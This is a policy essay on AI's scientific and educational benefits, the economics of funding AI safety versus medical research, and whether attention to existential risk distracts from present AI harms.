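A growing backlog of ideas also has a benefit. A laboratory with a hundred ideas and time for ten experiments can pick the best ten. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this choice as the central problem once reasoning is abundant, and proposes that AI agents choose what to pursue by weighing an idea's plausibility, the resources needed to examine it and how much the answer would reduce uncertainty. If AI gets good at choosing, laboratories will learn more from the same number of experiments.

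AI might also replace some experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers' work on "virtual cells", models meant to predict how a cell will respond to a drug without a laboratory test. But the data to train such models is scarce, and most of it has to come from real experiments. Paying for more laboratory work now would therefore test some current ideas and also supply data that could make some future tests unnecessary.

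Technology companies tend to emphasise access. Manyika and Hassabis, both senior figures at Google, argue in *AI is transforming science* (2026) that more researchers need AI tools. That may well be true for scientists in poor countries. Elsewhere, many researchers already have the tools but can't use them well. In a 2025 survey cited by Issues in Science and Technology (2026), 58% of researchers used AI, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a better list of what's missing. It includes access, but puts validating AI's ideas first, and adds datasets that AI agents can use and a peer review system that can cope with the extra papers.

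### Access to an AI tutor is not the same as learning

The best evidence on access comes from education, where researchers have given AI tutors to randomly chosen classes and not to others. They measure the results in standard deviations (SD), which describe how spread out students' scores are. A gain of about a quarter of an SD moves a student from the middle of the group to around the 60th percentile.

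AI tutors are good enough to teach. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Those with AI tutors improved about as much as those with human tutors, meaning within 0.25 standard deviations. That is a generous margin, but the result makes it hard to blame disappointing classroom trials on the models' ability.

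The longest of those trials took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) randomly chose one or two grades in which struggling students would practise maths on the Khan Academy website, with help from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Over two years, the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. That's similar to what students gain from Khan Academy without AI.

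The most likely explanation is that students barely used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, in the second year the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. LA School Report describes even lower use of an AI tutoring programme elsewhere. Students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, though schools expected two half-hour sessions.

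The Tennessee programme was still inexpensive, at about $15 per student per year. Good human tutoring raises scores by roughly 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars per student. However, most of the programme's benefit probably came from the practice rather than the AI, which is a problem for anyone hoping to speed up AI's benefits.

In a trial in Sierra Leone, most students used an AI tutor for as long as the researchers had asked. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial covered 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms, half of which used Google's Gemini in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which the report equates to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. In the Gemini classrooms, 69% of students completed the requested twelve hours. *Measuring the impact of learning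 with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) puts the usual figure at around 5% when schools merely offer educational software.

Google ran this test of its own product, although it hired an outside organisation to write and administer the exams. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice as large as reported. Gemini was also only one part of the programme. Teachers set the goals, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, and nobody tested that lesson plan without the AI. Students who were already good at maths gained the most, so such a programme could widen the gap between strong and weak students even while raising the average.

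A third trial found lower grades among students with access to an AI tutor, though this may not mean that the tutor did harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors to teach with or without an AI assistant in their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

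However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant. That is fairly good evidence that most students ignore AI tutors. If using the assistant caused the whole drop, each user's grade would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student into the bottom 1%, which isn't believable. Having the assistant may have changed how instructors taught, or the two small groups of instructors may have differed by chance. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying one. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors hurt students.

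Instructors can get much better results when they design AI tools for their own classes. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to do this and gave them technical support in the largest of the university trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, which covered 7,200 students. Some classes got their tools immediately and others a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Maryland's instructors could also customise their assistant, but most left it on the default setting. The 19-university trial was too small to show which designs worked best, and an ordinary department may not have researchers to fix the software.

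Supervision can matter as much as the software. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied supervised Khan Academy sessions in Indian schools. The sessions raised students' practice from 7 minutes a week to 47, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. A ministry that bought a licence for every student and changed nothing else would probably get a result closer to Maryland's.

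### What governments could change, and how soon

The gains from wider use are harder to estimate for a whole economy than for a classroom. The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the more careful attempts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took the tasks that AI could affect, about 20% of the US economy, and assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of them within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of about 14% gives a rise in productivity of roughly 0.66% over the decade.

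If people used AI for all of those tasks, the same arithmetic would give about 2.9%. Wider adoption could therefore matter a great deal, but in this calculation most of the tasks left out are ones where AI wouldn't pay for itself, and no government can fix that by removing a rule. The estimate is probably much too low by now, because it relied on studies of early chatbots and left out any effect of AI on scientific progress, where optimists expect the largest gains.

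Governments control some of these obstacles, and approval rules are among the cheapest to change. A regulator needs little more than expert staff to decide what evidence it will accept from a simulation. In 2025, however, the US government announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said drug reviewers would keep theirs. Even so, an agency that expects many more applications would normally be hiring.

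Governments also control a lot of useful data. Synthetic control arms require good records of how untreated patients fared, and hospitals and public insurers hold millions of such records in incompatible formats. Drug companies often withhold the details of failed trials, though training a model to predict toxicity requires data on failures as much as successes. Laws could require more sharing, with privacy safeguards, but would probably take a few years to have much effect.

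Public procurement is powerful but easy for governments to misuse. Castro's proposal for adoption targets would have to define adoption carefully, because Tennessee would have scored 96% on a target that counted students who had tried an AI tutor. A school system would do better to buy the tutor together with lesson time and teacher training. The training needn't take long, since teachers in Sierra Leone got five to six hours in a single day.

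Public money probably helps most where no market exists. Drug companies have little reason to develop treatments for diseases that mainly affect poor people, or new antibiotics that doctors will keep in reserve. AI makes such drugs cheaper to find, but companies still need someone to buy them. Governments can promise to buy a successful product, as a group of donors did in 2009 when they committed $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines.

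Other obstacles will take much longer to remove, whatever governments decide. New laboratories need buildings and trained technicians. Schools and hospitals have to reorganise their work around a new tool, as offices did with computers. Some diseases also develop slowly, so researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia have to wait years to see who gets it. A good surrogate endpoint would shorten later trials, but someone has to run at least one trial long enough to show whether changing the surrogate also prevents the disease.

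## Where would an extra dollar or hour do more good?

Safety research gets a small share of what companies spend on AI, and many of AI's benefits depend on further work by laboratories, regulators and schools. These facts don't settle where the next dollar should go, because they don't show how much good it would do in either place. Suppose a family spends $20,000 on rent and $40 on smoke alarms. Another $20 alarm would do almost nothing if every room already had one, but it might save somebody's life if a room had none, and the ratio of rent to alarm spending would be about the same in both cases.

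To get from "few people work on AI's risks" to "the risks should come first", somebody has to compare the marginal returns.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders often compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. EA Forum's *ITN framework* describes versions of this test by Holden Karnofsky and Owen Cotton-Barratt. In Cotton-Barratt's version, the three factors multiply:

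- Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar would increase the effort.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done by an extra dollar. Suppose the world spends $4 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on medical research. Another $1 billion would raise safety spending by 25% and medical spending by 0.5%, so safety is 50 times as neglected. But the money would still do more good in medicine if a 1% increase in spending did more than 50 times as much good there as in safety, which might be the case if nobody knew how to make AI safe.

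Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish as more effort goes into a problem. It is a suitable test when returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. Raising spending from $1 billion to $2 billion would then do about as much good as raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion.

*Against neglectedness* argues that the neglectedness test ignores how steeply returns diminish, and that it fails for problems where work does little good until all the parts are in place. AI safety might be such a problem. A company that can tell when its models are lying, but can't prevent their theft, may not be much safer than before. Will MacAskill and two colleagues have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how the work already under way changes the value of more work, and allows for returns that stay constant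 or even rise.

If other funders are sensible and well informed, and want roughly what you want, they have probably left a neglected problem alone for a good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglectedness is then only weak evidence that an extra dollar or hour would do more good there. The case for spending more on AI's risks is therefore much stronger if companies have a reason to ignore good opportunities to reduce them.

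### Why companies would spend too little on catastrophes

Companies earn money from AI's benefits but would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe, so they undersupply protection against it, which economists call a market failure. Suppose a company could pay $100 million for a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to the world. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, the safeguard is worth just $10 million to its shareholders, who would be better off without it.

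The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma in an interview with Gilson (2026). Each company reasons that slowing down on its own wouldn't change much, so it might as well keep going.

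Making companies pay for the dangers they create would solve only part of this problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs, each of which takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The labs also race to win the market, and this contest accounts for 44% to 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing, depending on how dangerous full speed is. Those percentages come from an assumed scenario, and the comparison leaves out losses to anyone other than the labs.

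Many experts share the worry about underinvestment. In a survey cited by *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions and other frequent, smaller harms, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more", which suggests that respondents cared most about the severe dangers. However, the question didn't ask what they would give up in exchange, which made it easier to favor more safety research.

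Firms already have a financial reason to invest in some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Each agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad legal advice, so it has a reason to make the chatbot safer. In the model, competition generally drives these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may still invest too little, because its safety work helps every firm and it recovers only part of the gain through its fees. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, where customers' losses would be a tiny part of the damage. Public money for safety should therefore mostly go to preventing disasters that would hurt people who neither sell nor use the product.

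### Markets neglect some benefits too

But companies also neglect many benefits. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, discusses this market failure alongside the neglect of risks. It argues that companies may not use AI to test treatments nobody can patent, do basic neuroscience with no commercial use, or check whether published studies replicate. Each kind of work could help many people who would never pay the company that did it.

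Even profitable fields have gaps. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) found in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* that companies favor shorter cancer research projects over longer ones. Trials take longer for cancer prevention and early-stage treatments than for late-stage treatments. A company usually patents a drug before testing it in people, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell it without competition.

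Diseases of the poor are an even clearer case, because the patients can't pay much whether or not there is a patent. The world spent $4.17 billion on research into neglected diseases in 2023, nearly $650 million less than at the 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Governments supplied 63% of that, which the report calls a record low share. AI safety spending is probably also a few billion dollars a year, so in dollars the two fields are about equally neglected.

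| Extra work on | Would a company profit from it? |
|---|---|
| Office software, coding tools, patented drugs for rich countries | Usually |
| Models that don't make costly mistakes for customers | Mostly, though the developer may do too little |
| Cancer prevention and other treatments that need long trials | Only partly |
| Diseases of the poor, unpatentable treatments, basic science | Hardly |
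| Preventing catastrophes that would mostly hurt outsiders | Hardly |

The market-failure argument is a good reason to spend public money on preventing catastrophes before office software, but it gives no reason to put preventing catastrophes ahead of developing a malaria vaccine. Some benefits that markets neglect already have a large public funder, which weakens the case for giving them the next dollar. The US National Institutes of Health had a budget of about $47 billion in 2024, much of it for basic medical science, and no public body spends anything like that on AI safety. But a tuberculosis vaccine has no such funder, so anyone choosing between that and AI safety has to estimate what each would achieve.

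### How Jones puts a price on extinction risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to work out how much safety is worth. Jones starts with the value that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks, not from a judgment of what a particular person is worth. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

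To avoid a 1% risk of death, then, the average American should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. That's more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects perhaps 40 more years of life. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spreading the payment over that period comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. This estimate doesn't assume any concern for future generations, or even for other people.

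Jones uses Covid-19 to show that such sums aren't absurd. The US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits the comparison has limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. People could also see Covid killing their neighbours, and staying at home clearly made them safer. It's much less clear what a country would gain by spending 4% of GDP on AI safety.

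How much to spend therefore depends on both the willingness to pay and how effective the spending is. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Removing all the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, after Jones discounts the future slightly and accounts for the average person being older by then, with less life to lose.

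The best amount to spend is zero if

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1.

In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, which is above one, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also fall below one if the money were a fifth as effective.

In Jones's baseline, the optimal amount to spend on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. Halving the risk lowers that to 8.3%. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the optimal amount would be 7.2%, and if it would remove 80%, 12.5%. The 80% case falls below the baseline because a country needs less spending when that spending is very effective than when it is moderately effective.

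Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of the simulations, it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion. In 33.1%, it was best to spend nothing. The best budget fell between those amounts in under 2% of simulations, so a small budget was rarely best in this model.

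### A problem with the arithmetic

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP. In Jones's own numbers, eliminating all the removable risk is worth only 60% of one year's GDP, less than half that cost.

The formula appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up. If it counted all ten years in both calculations, the test figure would drop from 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending would fall to zero in the baseline case and presumably in most of the simulations too.

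Counting lives gives the same result. In the baseline, spending a full year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would lower extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points and save an expected 850,000 lives among 340 million Americans. That's about $34 million per life, while Jones values a life at $10 million. The first dollars spent would do more good than the average dollar, but each life saved would still cost well over $10 million.

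There is still a case for large spending, because Jones's baseline risk of 1% is low by the standards of the field. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the model includes the cost of all ten years of spending and keeps his other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year.

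*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similarly large number using a different method. In its model, a planner facing a 1% risk would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, and the paper concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But that figure is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no one is offering a way to do. It doesn't establish how much to spend on research that might help.

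Jones's model is also a poor guide to how much good the next billion dollars would do, because it assumes that each dollar does almost as much good after the first few hundred billion as at the start. In most research, a few projects are much better than the rest, and good funders pay for those first. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety could therefore be a terrible idea even if doubling today's budget were a very good one.

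### A break-even example

For the next billion dollars, it's easier to compare lives directly. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose $1 billion of safety work would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. Among 340 million Americans, that would save an expected 34,000 lives. Suppose another $1 billion would make a treatment that saves 34,000 American lives a year available one year sooner. People would have got the treatment eventually, so the gain is one year's worth of lives, also 34,000. On these numbers, the two are equally good uses of the money.

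The answer moves in proportion to the effectiveness of the safety work:

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion (percentage points) | Expected American lives saved | Cost per life | Equivalent to having the treatment sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34,000 | $29,000 | 1 year |
| 0.001 | 3,400 | $290,000 | 5 weeks |
| 0.0001 | 340 | $2.9 million | 4 days |
| 0.00001 | 34 | $29 million | 9 hours |

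At $10 million per life, the safety work is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by 0.00003 percentage points. Work that does anything useful should pass that test easily. Doing more good than the treatment is much harder. A safety programme could be an excellent use of public money compared with most of what governments buy and still be a worse use than speeding up a good drug.

Published guesses about effectiveness fall towards the lower end of the table. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 expected American lives, or about 450 per $1 billion. Even with a low value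 per life and a steep discount for the delay, they value the result at $646 billion, which is more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point cut in risk is more likely, which would mean saving about 2,300 lives per $1 billion. Jones's baseline implies only 30 or 40. Most of the spending Shulman and Thornley propose would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so we can't infer much about the marginal return to AI safety from their average.

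The comparison also depends on whose lives count. IFP cites an estimate that a set of missing medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Getting all of them one month sooner would save 300,000 people, hardly any of them American. If $1 billion could do that, the same amount spent on safety would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.004 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation, given a world population of 8.2 billion. Another $1 billion would raise spending on neglected diseases by almost a quarter, so a one-month speedup seems achievable.

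The comparison should count the same people on both sides. Those vaccines have little value to someone who counts only Americans, while someone who counts everyone must also multiply the benefit of the safety work by 24. Counting people who might be born later would favour the safety work much more, but whether they should count is a separate dispute.

### Nobody has measured what safety spending achieves

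Everything in the table depends on its first column, and nobody knows what number belongs there. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) says that nobody has measured how far safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Jones ended a 2025 talk by asking what evidence there is on effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 points by imagining thousands of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. That may be true, but it restates their guess without giving evidence for it.

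The number could even be negative. A reader commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) points out that many people working on AI risk accuse each other of making it worse. This is a reasonable concern, since research that makes models more obedient can also make them more useful and speed up the AI race. A funder who is 60% sure that a project lowers the risk, and 40% sure that it raises it by the same amount, should count only a fifth of the hoped-for benefit.

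This is a serious objection to spending 1% of GDP next year, but a weaker one to spending another billion, because we know little about what works partly because so little has been spent on finding out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes some of this ignorance to the lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Researchers can't observe how often the world avoids extinction, but they can at least identify useless projects by testing whether a monitor catches an AI agent told to misbehave, or whether a safeguard still works after a month of attacks.

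A preference for measurable results would also rule out many of the benefits that markets neglect. Nobody can say how many lives $1 billion of basic neuroscience will save. If that uncertainty doesn't count against neuroscience, it shouldn't count against safety research either. Measurability does count in favour of vaccines, because a trial can show whether one works before anyone pays for it on a large scale.

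### Money may not be what the field lacks

Olson estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, Jones's budget of $310 billion a year would give each of them about $1 billion annually. Even if the true number is ten times higher, the field couldn't spend that sensibly, because new researchers need training from experienced ones, who would have to stop doing research to provide it. The same reader who asked about effectiveness feared that $100 billion a year would do more harm than good.

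When skilled people are scarce, an extra dollar and an extra hour can do quite different amounts of good. Another million dollars might do little for a team that can't find anyone to hire, while ten more hours a week from a first-rate researcher might do a lot. A company can move skilled researchers from one project to another, but a charity can't easily do that with a grant.

Policy can also redirect computing power. Gan examines whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the baseline scenario, taking it from capability research sacrifices less once that research uses more than 64% of a company's compute. Gan places Anthropic above that threshold, though this counts compute for free users and internal use as research. If Gan is right, the way to get more safety research with the least sacrifice may be to train the next model a little later,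 without taking anything away from hospitals or schools.

Some protective measures depend more on money than on AI researchers. Shulman and Thornley's package includes a network to look for new pathogens in American wastewater, which would cost about $18 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run. Governments could also stockpile protective equipment. These measures could use a large budget fairly quickly, and they would help against a virus that somebody designed with AI, though they wouldn't do much about a model that escaped human control.

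### The risk estimates are judgments

The survey that gave Jones his 5% and 10% asked people to judge an event that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley call their own estimates "difficult judgment-calls", and note that in an earlier survey, machine learning researchers' answers changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. Any error in the risk estimate also changes the estimated value of the spending. If money removes a fixed share of the risk, someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% should expect a tenth as much benefit from each dollar as someone who thinks it is 1%. That moves the safety work down one row of the table, for example from five weeks of faster treatment to four days.

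Some measures against catastrophe can be justified without estimating the chance of extinction. Pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 have happened roughly once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid to the US at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley say their pandemic measures would cost less than that. There is no similar record from which to estimate the risk of losing control over AI.

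*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the weak evidence as a reason to put benefits first, at least when funding science in general. It finds little evidence that faster science makes extinction much more likely, and gives about even odds that faster science can make it less likely. It therefore recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk separately, with more weight on faster science. That advice is reasonable for someone funding chemistry or cancer research, but less useful for frontier AI, where the researchers who know the technology best typically put the risk at 5% or more.

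## Does attention to one side take attention from the other?

Pursuing AI's benefits and reducing its risks separately works only if neither effort uses up what the other needs. Both need time in the legislative session, which a government can't borrow as it can money. Policy attention would be zero-sum if every hour spent on AI's risks meant an hour less on its benefits. Among people reading the news, the evidence suggests that worrying about one AI danger doesn't crowd out worry about another. A tradeoff is more likely in legislatures, but hardly anyone has measured it.

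### How an agenda fills up

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, explain how governments choose which problems to deal with (this is the political scientist Bryan Jones, not the economist Charles Jones). In their account, officials usually get more information from lobbyists, agencies and researchers than they can use, and the hard part is deciding what to ignore. Taking up one problem almost always leaves less room on the agenda for others, which can produce what they call a "crowding effect". A warning that would lead to a new law in a quiet year may get nowhere in a busy one. So an AI bill can fail because of a war or a budget fight, even if no one has decided that AI matters less.

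Governments can work on many issues at once because each committee or agency handles its own. Issues compete more for attention when one needs a decision from the people at the top. Political scientists call this move from many issues to one decision the "serial shift". Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, asks whether this shift might even draw attention to the issues left out.

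In the US Senate, the health committee handles drug approval and the commerce committee handles much of technology policy. Their staffs can work on a bill to speed up drug approval and a frontier AI bill in the same week. If the commerce committee spends an extra day on frontier AI, it is more likely to take that day from fisheries or highway safety than from faster drug approval. The two bills would compete directly if both needed a contested vote late in the session or relied on the same few experts. They might also compete for news coverage.

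### Why attention can grow for a whole subject

Attention to AI as a whole can also grow at the expense of other subjects. Britain's October 2026 package, for instance, put new money into both AI growth and AI security.

However, benefits and risks can compete for reasons that have little to do with time. Jones and Baumgartner argue that each policy has an image, meaning the few aspects of it that non-specialists notice. Americans associated nuclear power with progress in the 1950s, but by the 1960s they associated it with environmental damage, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists may know about a danger for years while everyone else disregards it, and policy can then shift abruptly when the image changes.

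Different worries about nuclear power grew at the same time, at the expense of its hopeful image. If AI follows the same pattern, people who worry about biased algorithms and people who worry about extinction will tend to help each other, and both will compete for attention with people promoting AI's benefits. But this is only one historical case, and many of the critics expect the two kinds of worry to compete with each other.

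### The distraction argument

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Nature* responded with an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and legislative attention away from existing ones. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), say present harms face a "visibility gap" when influential agendas focus elsewhere.

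*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two claims: that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and that these effects distract from present harms. Both claims need evidence. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment needn't make anyone neglect present harms. But the paper accepts that distraction is possible when people discuss only future systems and explicitly play down current harms, or when executives use the discussion to argue for self-regulation.

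The opposing view is that attention to one kind of concern increases attention to the other. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic Omidyar Network, points out that both groups want guardrails and public oversight, though for different reasons. He thinks their infighting is the real distraction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong and that the two groups had often benefited from each other's work.

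A law requiring outside tests could plausibly address one risk without taking attention from another, since the same inspectors could check a model for bias and for whether it helps people make biological weapons. This is less plausible when a foundation has one grant to give, or when a committee has time for one bill and must choose between chatbots' effects on children and the theft of model weights.

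### What reading about doomsday does to people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

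The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions about one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

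Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI, mainly on whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Study 1 asked only about capability, but its question partly confused capability with likelihood, so the later studies separated the ratings.

The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised the capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Mostly they didn't:

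| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

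The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted here because the researchers ran many tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

Six of the seven changes were increases, though only one was significant. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in how much people in Study 2 thought immediate harms would matter. Distraction would cause such a fall, but this one narrowly missed significance, and Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every outcome instead of one of each kind, found a slight increase.

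Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people forget about present harms. They are only weak evidence for the complements argument, because the one significant increase didn't clearly reappear in Study 3.

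The experiments can't settle how governments behave. A participant could give every risk a ten, but a committee chair who uses a hearing date for one subject can't use it for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly says that the findings leave questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention open. Reading five headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

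The published tests of distraction also compare distant risks with present ones. One group read about AI's benefits, but the article doesn't test whether good news about AI makes people less concerned about its dangers. That test would matter more to a government choosing between benefits and risks.

### What happened when the fashion changed

American policy still addressed present harms when existential risk became prominent in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results, and it also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British summit at Bletchley Park the same week focused more on severe dangers, which were the subject of three of its four discussions of risk. The fourth concerned harms to society, such as threats to democracy and civil rights. An international summit may have good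 reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, so this focus doesn't necessarily mean that British officials had stopped caring about other harms.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. In November, ten American philanthropies announced over $200 million for work on AI's present harms and its use in the public interest. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before it. But ChatGPT was increasing interest in every AI subject at the same time, so this evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

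Governments later put more emphasis on AI's opportunities, with different results in different countries. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both its rules on frontier models and its measures against discrimination. Britain kept its work on severe dangers when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, but said the institute would not focus on bias. The American case fits the idea that the two risk agendas gain and lose support together, while the British case is closer to what the critics fear.

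### Do voters want speed or safety?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September survey of 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, 64% said "too quickly" and 8% said "too slowly" (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In February the figures were 63% and 2% (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a January Fox News poll they were 59% and 6% (cited in RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*).

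The share who were content with the pace varied much more, from 33% in the Fox poll to 19% in the Pew poll, where another 16% chose "not sure". Many people without a strong opinion probably call the pace about right when "not sure" isn't offered as an answer.

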